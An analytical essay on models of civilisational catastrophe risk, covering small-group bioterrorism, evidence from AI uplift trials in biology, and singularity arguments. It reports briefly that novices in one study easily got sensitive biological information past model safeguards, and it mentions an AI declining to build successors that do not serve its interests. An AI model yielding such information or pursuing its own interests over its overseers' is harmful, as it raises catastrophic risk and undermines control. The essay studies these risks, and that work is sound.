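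In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) make growth central to their model and reject Sotos's constant E, because they think technological civilisations either keep advancing or run out of resources. They expect the number of dangerous actors to rise as equipment gets cheaper, and they suggest that it could rise faster than prices fall, because many more people have modest means than large fortunes. Using an estimate of wealth inequality in the United States, they calculate that halving a price triples the number of people who can afford the product. They conclude that the risk could go from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade", perhaps starting in the 2020s, unless a smaller disaster halts technical progress first.

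Their text is an unfinished draft that still contains their questions to each other and has a row of question marks in place of one equation. Some of its numbers are wrong. A table of how risk accumulates without technical progress gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.95 after 100 periods, but their formula gives about 0.095. This error weakens their case, because it makes a world without progress look far more dangerous than it would be and so understates the effect of growth.

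A more serious error affects their main curve. They say the number of actors doubles every two years, but the expression they plot, e^(0.5t), doubles every 1.4 years. They also multiply the number of actors at time *t* by *t*, as though all of today's actors had been present from the start, when they should have added up the number in each year. The formula needs a product over successive years, rather than this shortcut, because each year has its own number of actors. This answers a question in one of the draft's notes.

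Correcting both errors delays the catastrophe, but most of the risk still builds up within about a decade. The original curve starts with one actor who has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing the catastrophe, and it reaches a 50% risk after about 17 years. The corrected curve reaches 50% after 29 years. It rises from 10% to 90% in about nine years, compared with five and a half for the original. The rise is quick because each doubling of E doubles the hazard rate, so the risk goes from small to large within a few doublings.

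They also present a steeper version, in which the technology itself becomes more dangerous as it spreads and the risk of catastrophe rises from 2% to near certainty in less than a year. This version should be disregarded because its formula gives a single actor more than a 100% chance of causing a catastrophe before the end of the third year. The draft includes a question about how to prevent this.

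Shovelain and Turchin are right that growth makes the starting values matter surprisingly little. In the example with 10,000 people, making P ten times smaller raises the median from about 700 years to 7,000 if E stays constant. But if E doubles every two years, the same change delays the median by less than seven years, the time E takes to grow tenfold. Someone who expects such growth can therefore be worried without knowing much about P.

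The argument therefore depends on whether E grows like this, and there is little evidence that it does. Shovelain and Turchin point to falling prices for computing and DNA sequencing, and to a thousandfold increase in the number of computer viruses during the 1980s. But falling prices don't show how many people could complete an attack with these tools, and someone can write and release a computer virus without leaving their desk. Sotos's PubMed search gives a total for eight years but no rate of growth, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

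### Failed attacks, defences and shared causes

Sotos assumes that a weapon never fails once someone triggers it. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the hazard rate would be a thousand times lower, and the median in his example would be almost 700,000 years. One could redefine P as the yearly chance of a successful attack, but then a low P might mean either that people are peaceful or that the weapon is difficult to use, and these call for different policies. The model also leaves out any effect of failed attempts, which people would notice and might respond to by tightening the law or preparing defences.

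*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* instead estimates the risk from past attacks. It uses earlier findings that deaths from terrorism follow a power law, in which the chance of an attack falls by a constant factor each time the death toll grows tenfold. For biological and chemical terrorism, that factor is about three. Extending the pattern gives an attack about a 0.0014% chance of killing more than five billion people. With one attack per year, the median wait for such an event is about 49,000 years, some seventy times as long as in Sotos's example. In the paper's calculation, perhaps a tenth of those events would eventually lead to extinction.

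This approach uses real data, but it extends a pattern in mostly small attacks across more than nine powers of ten. It also assumes that future attackers will be no more capable or numerous than past ones, which is the point in dispute. If the number of attacks doubled every two years, Sotos's conversion would shorten 49,000 years to 28. Estimates from the two approaches differ by a factor of seventy if nothing changes, but by only twelve years under rapid growth.

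In the model, defences reduce E, because E excludes actors whose attacks would fail against them. Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that defences will bring E to zero and keep it there. Different attacks may need different defences. If living things had a million weaknesses, and closing each one took a year, civilisation would be exposed for a million years. A new vaccine or drug helps only after people have detected the outbreak and developed, manufactured and distributed the remedy, perhaps in billions of doses. Leaders also have to make the right decisions in time. And an attack might destroy civilisation without killing most people directly, if it disrupted the industries that keep a crowded world alive.

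One successful defence would therefore not be enough, but it doesn't follow that attackers will always be ahead. The example of a million weaknesses assumes that somebody can exploit each one before it closes, and that no general measure, such as cleaning the air in buildings, works against many pathogens at once. Periods of safety would also lengthen a civilisation's life. If defences reduced E to zero half the time, the median date would be twice as far away.

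The model probably overstates the risk by assuming that people act independently. A shared cause, such as a war or an apocalyptic movement, could lead many people to attack in the same years. If each person's average yearly chance stayed the same, more years would then pass without an attack. In the extreme case, all 10,000 people attack together or not at all, and the yearly risk falls from one in a thousand to one in ten million. Copying would instead increase the risk, because a failed attack that inspired others would raise P for everyone who heard about it.

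P is also likely to change as E grows. The first people to master a technique tend to be specialists with careers to lose and colleagues who would notice odd behaviour. Later users may have neither, so P could rise as the technique spreads. Licensing or safer equipment could lower P. If P halved every time E doubled, the hazard rate would stay the same and the dangerous decade would never come. Sotos acknowledges that neither number would be constant in a real civilisation, and suggests adding up separate values for different groups and technologies.

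### Whether unequal or uncertain risks are worse

Sotos claims that his results, though gloomy, are a civilisation's "best-case outcome" for a given average P, because any spread of P around that average lowers survival. This is true if P differs between actors, but false if they share one P whose value is uncertain.

If two people each have a 10% chance of ending civilisation this year, it survives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If one has a 20% chance and the other has none, the average is the same but the chance of survival falls to 80%. For a fixed average, the product of the survival probabilities is largest when they are all equal, so differences between people lower the chance that civilisation survives.

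With small risks, however, this effect almost disappears. If one person carried all the risk in the example of 10,000 people, that person would have a 0.1% chance per year of destroying civilisation, and civilisation's chance of surviving the year would fall only from 99.90005% to 99.9%. Sotos makes the effect look larger by imagining one actor who is certain to attack, which reduces the median to zero. But among 10,000 people, that actor raises the average P to at least one in ten thousand, a thousand times the value in the example, and this higher average causes nearly all of the fall in the median.

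Suppose nobody knows the shared value of P, and the hazard rate EP is equally likely to be 0 or 0.01 per year. Over 500 years, civilisation certainly survives in the first case and has less than a 1% chance in the second, so its overall chance of survival is about 50%. At the average hazard rate of 0.005, it would be only 8%. Averaging over the values of P gives a higher chance of survival than using the average P, because (1 − P)^(Ey) curves upwards as a function of P whenever Ey is greater than one. Sotos cites the exponent as his reason for expecting lower survival, but it has the opposite effect here.

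Long survival would also be evidence that the hazard rate was low. In this example, a hundred years without a catastrophe raises the probability that the rate is zero from 50% to 73% and lowers the expected risk for the next year from 0.5% to 0.27%, even though the actual rate has not changed.

Accounting for the uncertainty barely lowers the risk in the short run. Over ten years, the risk falls from 4.9% to 4.8%. The correction matters over centuries, because a small share of very safe civilisations would eventually make up nearly all the survivors. It matters most for Sotos's suggestion that short lifetimes explain why the galaxy seems empty.

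### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sotos sorts people into those who can end civilisation and those who can't. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) treats this capability as a matter of degree, and asks whether biological attacks are more likely to come from the many actors with few resources or the few with a great deal of power. In its model, an attacker has to complete a chain of steps between forming the intention and causing a biological event. The chance of completing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power is distributed across actors according to a power law, so weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones.

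Suppose, for illustration, that weak actors are a thousand times as numerous as strong ones, and that a weak actor has a 10% chance of completing each step of an attack while a strong one has a 90% chance. If an attack takes five steps, the strong actors as a group succeed about 59 times as often as the weak ones. If it takes only two, the weak actors succeed about twelve times as often as the strong ones. Each extra step multiplies the ratio of strong actors' successes to weak actors' successes by nine.

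*Who Should We Fear More* finds that if a destructive event occurred, the person or group behind it would probably be powerful, but weaker actors could quickly become the more likely source if fewer steps were needed. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits actors the most. This suggests keeping the steps difficult and making them hard to skip.

Montague, a scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, replies in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that one step is so much harder than the others that weak actors hardly matter. Montague describes Sandberg and Nelson as having argued that individuals with few resources together pose most of the danger. In their abstract, however, they name powerful actors as the likelier source unless the chain of steps becomes short, so the disagreement is about how the danger changes as biotechnology gets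 easier. Nelson has also criticised the focus on individuals more recently, in an article with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes their complaint that attention to a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

Montague argues that the critical step is finding out whether a new organism will spread. Spread depends mostly on the hosts and surroundings, he says, and these are vastly more complicated than the organism, so nobody can calculate it from the organism's design. Developers would have to test the organism in realistic conditions and test again after each change to the design. Better software would not remove the need for these tests, in his view, because developers would still lack data about the real world. He concludes that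 only a well-funded group that intends harm could produce a new agent capable of global catastrophe.

Such a programme would be large enough to detect. Realistic tests are expensive and leave traces that intelligence agencies can look for, while the authorities might notice tests in the open. Montague thinks most states would not bother, because they have easier ways to wage war. He is more concerned about organisations with committed members and shared resources, such as Aum Shinrikyo.

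If he is right, Sotos's PubMed count is almost irrelevant, because E would be a small number of organisations rather than a large number of scientists. A small E would not make the world safe by itself. Twenty organisations, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of ending civilisation, would give a median survival time of 35 years, slightly shorter than for 180,000 people with a one-in-ten-million chance each. But governments can watch twenty organisations much more closely than 180,000 people. If they stopped nine attacks in ten, the median would rise to about 350 years.

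The weak point in Montague's argument is his estimate that this step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier ones, which he doesn't support with measurements. His claim is also limited to new, designed organisms, so it doesn't cover an accidental leak of a natural pathogen, although P in Sotos's model includes accidents. Montague names agriculture as a likely exception, because farms are uniform and controlled, which would make it easier to test whether an agent would spread there.

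Smallpox is another partial exception. The disease is already known to spread, and Montague thinks synthesising the virus is the only plausible way for an attacker to obtain it. He expects existing vaccines and medical knowledge to make an outbreak manageable, which is plausible if governments act quickly.

These exceptions count against Montague's policy advice. He would put less effort into controlling access to biotechnology, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, because a group rich enough to develop a new agent could evade the controls and a poor one would fail anyway. He adds that controls slow down researchers developing defences. But screening could still stop a poorly funded group from obtaining a known pathogen, and his argument about the cost of testing new pathogens doesn't rule that out.

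## What small groups have done and what AI adds

Sotos's formula uses the number of capable actors, E, and the yearly chance that each one attacks, P. He had to assume a value for P. The few groups and individuals who have attacked people with unconventional weapons provide some evidence about both numbers, although none came close to ending a civilisation.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

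Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group that wanted to end the present world. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, recount how its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the cult had to start the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After he failed to win a seat in the Japanese parliament, the cult turned to violence. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine that could cause earthquakes. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

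Despite all this, the cult killed about twenty people with chemical weapons. It killed eight with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, and thirteen when it released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, which also injured thousands. Its attempts to spread disease killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, and at least one of them used a harmless strain. The death toll was this low partly because the cult worked in secret under a leader whom nobody could safely contradict, and made the subway sarin in a hurry because it expected a police raid. Sarin also doesn't spread from person to person, so a more competent attack would still have been local. The apocalypse the cult wanted would have required a world war fought by other people.

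The anthrax letters of 2001 were nearly the reverse case. In September and October, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and seventeen fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a specialist with an excellent laboratory. He does not seem to have been trying to kill as many people as he could, since some of the letters named anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin. Anthrax also hardly ever spreads from person to person.

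Aum wanted to cause a catastrophe but lacked a weapon that could do it, while the anthrax attacker had a limited weapon and no such motive. Neither could have ended civilisation, so neither would count towards E. But P is unlikely to be zero, because Aum shows that a rich and organised group can want a catastrophe. Two cases are far too few to estimate a yearly rate.

### Who might want to destroy humanity

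Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had one. Someone who wanted to cause extinction would have to be suicidal, because they would die as well, and also "omnicidal", meaning that they wanted every other human to die. This excludes most terrorists and nearly all states, whose aims require that their own people survive. Torres sorts the remaining danger into five types of agent. One of them, superintelligent machines, belongs under takeover. The other four are human:

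- Idiosyncratic actors have private motives, such as revenge. Torres's examples include the two students who killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999, and Marvin Heemeyer, who took an armoured bulldozer to one building after another in a Colorado town after a zoning dispute. Torres suspects that this type has the most potential members.
- Ecoterrorists believe that the Earth would be better off without humans, or at least without industry. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted to destroy technological civilisation rather than the human species.
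- Religious terrorists are most dangerous when they believe that they are fighting the last battle in history, as Aum did.
- Rogue states are unlikely to choose extinction, but one of them might impose a permanent dictatorship on the world.

A shorter article, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), adds negative utilitarians, who think morality consists in minimising suffering. Some versions of this view seem to imply that it would be best if nobody were alive to suffer.

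Torres found no notable group that was both suicidal and omnicidal. Aum expected its own faithful to survive, and the 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 did not try to kill anyone else. This is reassuring about deliberate extinction, but less so about self-destruction as a whole, because someone can want civilisation to collapse without wanting to die, as Kaczynski did.

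The button is weaker evidence because it leaves out everything that makes a real attack hard. Torres thinks it plausible that the Columbine killers would have pressed it, and perhaps they would have. But a person who has to work for years, buy equipment and keep a secret has many chances to fail, get caught or change their mind. The number of people who would press a button is relevant to P only if weapons ever become nearly that easy to use.

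Someone with no motive to cause a catastrophe could still cause one by accident. Torres imagines 500 people with such a button, each with a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. By the same arithmetic as in Sotos's model, the chance of a catastrophe within the decade is then just over 99%. The 1% is invented, but laboratories do make mistakes. Torres notes that the US Centers for Disease Control accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with a dangerous strain of bird flu, and argues that hobbyists with less supervision could do worse.

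Torres also expects apocalyptic and environmental violence to grow as the climate changes and species die out, since people under severe stress often turn to stories about the end of the world. Torres may have a point, but supports it partly with polls, such as one from 2010 in which 41% of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Very few of those people would try to hasten his return. Kallenborn and Ackerman make the relevant distinction between believers who wait for the end and believers who think they must cause it.

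### The case for scepticism

Kallenborn and Ackerman define existential terrorism as action by a non-state group or individual that might cause extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, whether or not anyone intends it. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would like to exterminate humanity, but they conclude that the likelihood of terrorists doing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term".

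Their best argument is that this kind of harm is much harder for one person to do than for several people working together, and a group needs a shared reason. Delusion, despair and private revenge can drive an individual but rarely unite a group. Only a few ideologies could, and Kallenborn and Ackerman's list of them is close to Torres's: destroying a corrupt world to make way for a better one, saving nature from humans, and ending suffering. Very few groups of this kind have existed. One, called RISE, hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of people it considered enlightened. In Sotos's model, the people with the highest P mostly act alone, and people acting alone are the least likely to count towards E.

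They think biotechnology is the only existing weapon with which terrorists could even plausibly threaten humanity directly, because a contagious organism multiplies by itself. Terrorists could not get enough nuclear weapons, so they would have to trick or provoke states into a nuclear war, which depends on frightened governments reacting in a particular way. Terrorists could also do existential harm indirectly, for example by sabotaging a mission to deflect an asteroid, or by carrying out an attack so alarming that governments restrict the research needed to stop a later pandemic. Such acts might take only modest skill, but they would threaten humanity only if some other disaster was already on its way.

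Kallenborn and Ackerman did not calculate the likelihood, and they call their ratings of each route preliminary. They also report that experts disagree about biotechnology, with some thinking the technical obstacles will persist and others thinking engineered threats are close to certain. They expect that terrorists might be able to use an "existential-level microbe" at some point "in the not-too-distant future", so their scepticism is mostly about the present. It is based on the difficulty of the science and the need for accomplices, and an AI system that did the work of several specialists would reduce both.

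### The Rees and Pinker bet

Martin Rees, the British astronomer, has worried for decades about what one irrational or careless person might do with a powerful technology. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that bioterror or "bioerror" (an accident with the same effect as an attack) would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined, took the other side in 2017, for a stake of $400.

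Covid-19 then killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020 alone, and nobody disputes that this meets the threshold. Rees wins the bet if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker wins if it passed to people from animals without a laboratory's involvement. Many virologists favour an animal origin and some intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory accident, but nobody has produced evidence that settles the question, and the Chinese authorities have not released all the records that might.

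We can learn rather little about E and P from the bet, whoever wins. If Rees wins, that would show that an accident can kill on a huge scale, but not that terrorists can. A million casualties is also about one person in 8,000, far below the 15% that Bostrom counts as devastation.

### Whether AI helps novices

The usual worry about AI and biology is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could give beginners the skills of trained biologists and so raise E. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory with the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic,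 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps for making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

The main test was whether a participant could complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

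The models may still have helped. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though even this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and with the rates it actually got, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

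Some smaller findings help explain the result. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, errors that beginners would have struggled to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

Five beginners finished the core tasks with only the internet for guidance. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials, hide from anyone or join the steps into one continuous project.

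The trial ran from June to August 2025, and participants got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that newer models could do.

The results are very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive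 information despite the safeguards.

The study had only 57 participants, but the contrast with the laboratory trial is too large to dismiss. Both teams used much the same models, so better models cannot explain the difference. AI seems to have been far more useful for answering questions about biology than for hands-on laboratory work.

Planning an attack falls between the two. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one such trial among seven developers, in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the groups with AI did notably better, which was one reason Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

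A newer and larger study is less alarming about biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper. The team came from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, and included Ackerman, co-author of *Existential Terrorism*. Some participants used an AI model from the start, some worked without one, and some wrote a plan alone and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some of the AI-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the team could confirm a material improvement only for radiological attacks. This is among the less worrying areas to find an effect, because radioactive material can contaminate a place and make people ill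 but doesn't multiply as a virus does.

AI does help novices, then, and it can help them a great deal with written tasks. There is little evidence that this help carries over to the laboratory, and the only evidence from a large trial is more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a known live virus from synthetic DNA. A beginner needs accurate guidance to succeed, but much can still go wrong after that, as it did for Hong's participants.

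### Whether AI helps experts

Most of the evidence on how much AI helps trained people comes from AI developers. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos 5. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

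Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having passed CB-1, though it says this is hard to judge with full confidence. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Its testers found Mythos 5 weak at producing original ideas and at recovering from serious errors. But Anthropic thinks the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

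In a defensive exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

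If that result held generally, it would matter a lot, because general microbiologists far outnumber experts on any one disease. But there were only six pairs, and no comparison group worked without AI, so the graders could only guess how much time it saved. The exercise also didn't require anyone to grow plants, and the generalists may simply have been better at it.

Anthropic has reached the same overall judgement about its later models. In July it decided that Claude Opus 5 had passed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reaches the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". Anthropic is assessing its own product and has a financial interest in the result. In its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR urges the company to run more tests on people, develop new tests with outsiders and commission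 independent assessments. These requests are reasonable, especially since Anthropic's newest automated CB-2 test dates from May.

Most users cannot get this much help. Anthropic blocks advanced biological work in the public version of Mythos 5 but lets vetted researchers use the model for it. Yet it admits that a determined, sophisticated state might have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it.

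The case that AI helps experts is therefore stronger than the case that it helps novices in the laboratory, although nobody has yet run a large controlled trial with experts. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that the more a user already knew, the more the model could help, and a trained biologist is much more likely than a beginner to spot a wrong answer. But experts also need the least help. The anthrax attacker was an expert, if the FBI identified him correctly, and the death toll stayed at five because of his choice of weapon and how he used it.

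### Whether the help is enough to end a civilisation

No experiment comes close to testing whether a small group could end a civilisation, so that claim rests on argument. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold for their hypothetical attacks at a hundred casualties. Hong's participants were making a harmless virus, and the best result in Anthropic's exercise was a plan for saving rice.

Part of the difficulty is that the trials measure ratios, whose effect depends on the risk without AI. In the earlier example of 10,000 capable people, the median survival time would fall from about 700 years to about 500 if AI multiplied every attacker's chance of success by 1.4, and to about 260 if it multiplied that chance by 2.62, the top of Hong's interval. But Kallenborn and Ackerman believe that almost nobody outside a government can end civilisation today. If they are right, E is close to zero, and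 multiplying it by 1.4 or even by 10 would barely change the risk.

AI would change a great deal if it gave a small chance of success to people who otherwise had none. A trial with 153 participants could easily miss this effect. If AI enabled one novice in a thousand to do something catastrophic, the trial would probably not have included such a person, but a million users would include a thousand of them. The weak results for novices are evidence against a large average effect, but they are less reassuring than they look because the danger might lie in the exceptions.

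There are good reasons to doubt that the exceptions could end civilisation. An attacker would probably need a new pathogen, since societies have survived the known ones, and designing one takes the originality that Anthropic's testers found lacking in Mythos 5. Better advice would also not replace the realistic tests that Montague considers unavoidable. Even after a terrible attack, civilisation could recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that a permanent collapse is extremely improbable.

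None of these is a permanent barrier. Models may become more original, as they have become better at most things, and Anthropic already thinks they may be able to replace world-class human experts in a few areas. The need for accomplices may be the most fragile protection. Grey and Segerie suggest that one motivated person with AI might do what used to take teams of experts. If so, people whose private hatreds could never recruit a group would no longer need one, and the people with the highest P would begin to count towards E.

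The same systems would also help defenders, who far outnumber attackers. In the rice exercise, planning a defence against an engineered disease apparently took two days instead of months. But a planned defence still has to go through Sotos's slow stages of testing, manufacture and distribution. AI would have to speed those up too before defenders could count on keeping pace with a contagious disease.

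## The argument for a singularity and the case against it

An AI system that can help a biologist can also help engineers build the next AI system. Each system might then help build a more capable one, causing the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good proposed in 1965. The main dispute now is how far and how fast the improvement would go.

### Good's machine and Vinge's dates

Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build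 one by the end of the twentieth century.

The weak point is the word "unquestionably". People designed the first machine, and it is better at design than they are, so it can produce something better than itself at least once. The definition does not guarantee that the second improvement will be as large as the first. If the improvements kept shrinking, their total could stay small even if they never stopped.

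In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range on decades of steady improvement in computer hardware, and he gave specific dates because enthusiasts had already been making similar claims for thirty years. Good's forecast has failed, but the period Vinge gave does not end for about four more years.

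Vernor Vinge expected the singularity to come abruptly, and he based his argument on evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines able to run such tests faster still would be as far from us as we are from other animals.

Hardware was an unreliable basis for predicting when a singularity would occur. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. But a few suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short. Even computers as powerful as the brain would still need the right software, and Vinge expected writing it to involve many false starts.

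### Chalmers's three steps

In 2010 Chalmers divided the argument into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. By AI he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. AI will arrive before long.
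2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

All three hold only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing such as a war or a ban intervenes. Under the same condition, they imply that AI++ will arrive before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

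Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He acknowledges two possible objections, that evolution was extraordinarily lucky and that something non-physical helps to run the brain, but finds neither persuasive. He measures intelligence entirely by what a system does and sets aside whether a machine could really think or feel, since a machine that behaved as if it were superintelligent would transform the world either way.

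The second premise depends on how people first make AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce cleverer babies. Simulating a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, which developers use to build today's leading systems, probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

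The third premise contains Good's argument, which relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can then design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such generations, intelligence is more than a hundred times its starting level. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

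Chalmers supports proportionality partly with the example of Alan Turing. He considers the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Such an observation cannot show that the hundredth improvement would be as large as the first. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill in design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both objections are sound. They leave the thesis unproved but do not refute it, so whether it holds depends on how research progresses in practice.

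### What could stop the process

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents people or machines from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war, an accident with nanotechnology or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. People might not want to build AI, governments might forbid it, and an AI+ might decline to build a successor that would not serve its interests. He does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the argument would then amount to saying that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. An upper limit on intelligence just above the human level, for instance, would make the third premise false rather than count as a defeater.

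All three premises could therefore be true of a civilisation that destroys itself before it builds AI++. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster bad enough to stop the process. The chance that a disaster comes first is 18% if AI++ is twenty years away and 63% if it is a century away. Chalmers grants that facts about AI alone cannot exclude such disasters. His loose timing protects the conclusion only against milder events. A setback of fifty years would make a forecast like Vinge's wrong but would make little difference to a claim about centuries.

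Chalmers thinks the motivational defeaters are the most likely. Vinge had already argued that they would fail because, even if every government were in deadly fear of the outcome, each advance in automation would bring such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed with Chalmers that the United States would not prevent AI, for the same reason. Von Neumann dismissed bans on similar grounds. The argument is strongest when many rivals could build the technology secretly. If only a few could, and each could see what the others were doing, they might hold back together. But a ban would probably have to hold from the beginning, since Chalmers suggests that a singularity might be inevitable if the first AI+ strongly valued creating more intelligent successors.

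### A minimal feedback model

Two effects determine how fast the process would run. AI systems do more research as they improve, but each improvement takes more research than the last. Let A be the capability of AI systems and R the total amount of research ever done on them. Suppose that

A = R^r,

and that AI systems do all the research, at a rate proportional to A. If r = 2, doubling the total research quadruples capability. If r = 0.5, doubling it raises capability by only 41%.

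To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling the systems also do research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinite capability |
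|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years | Never |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

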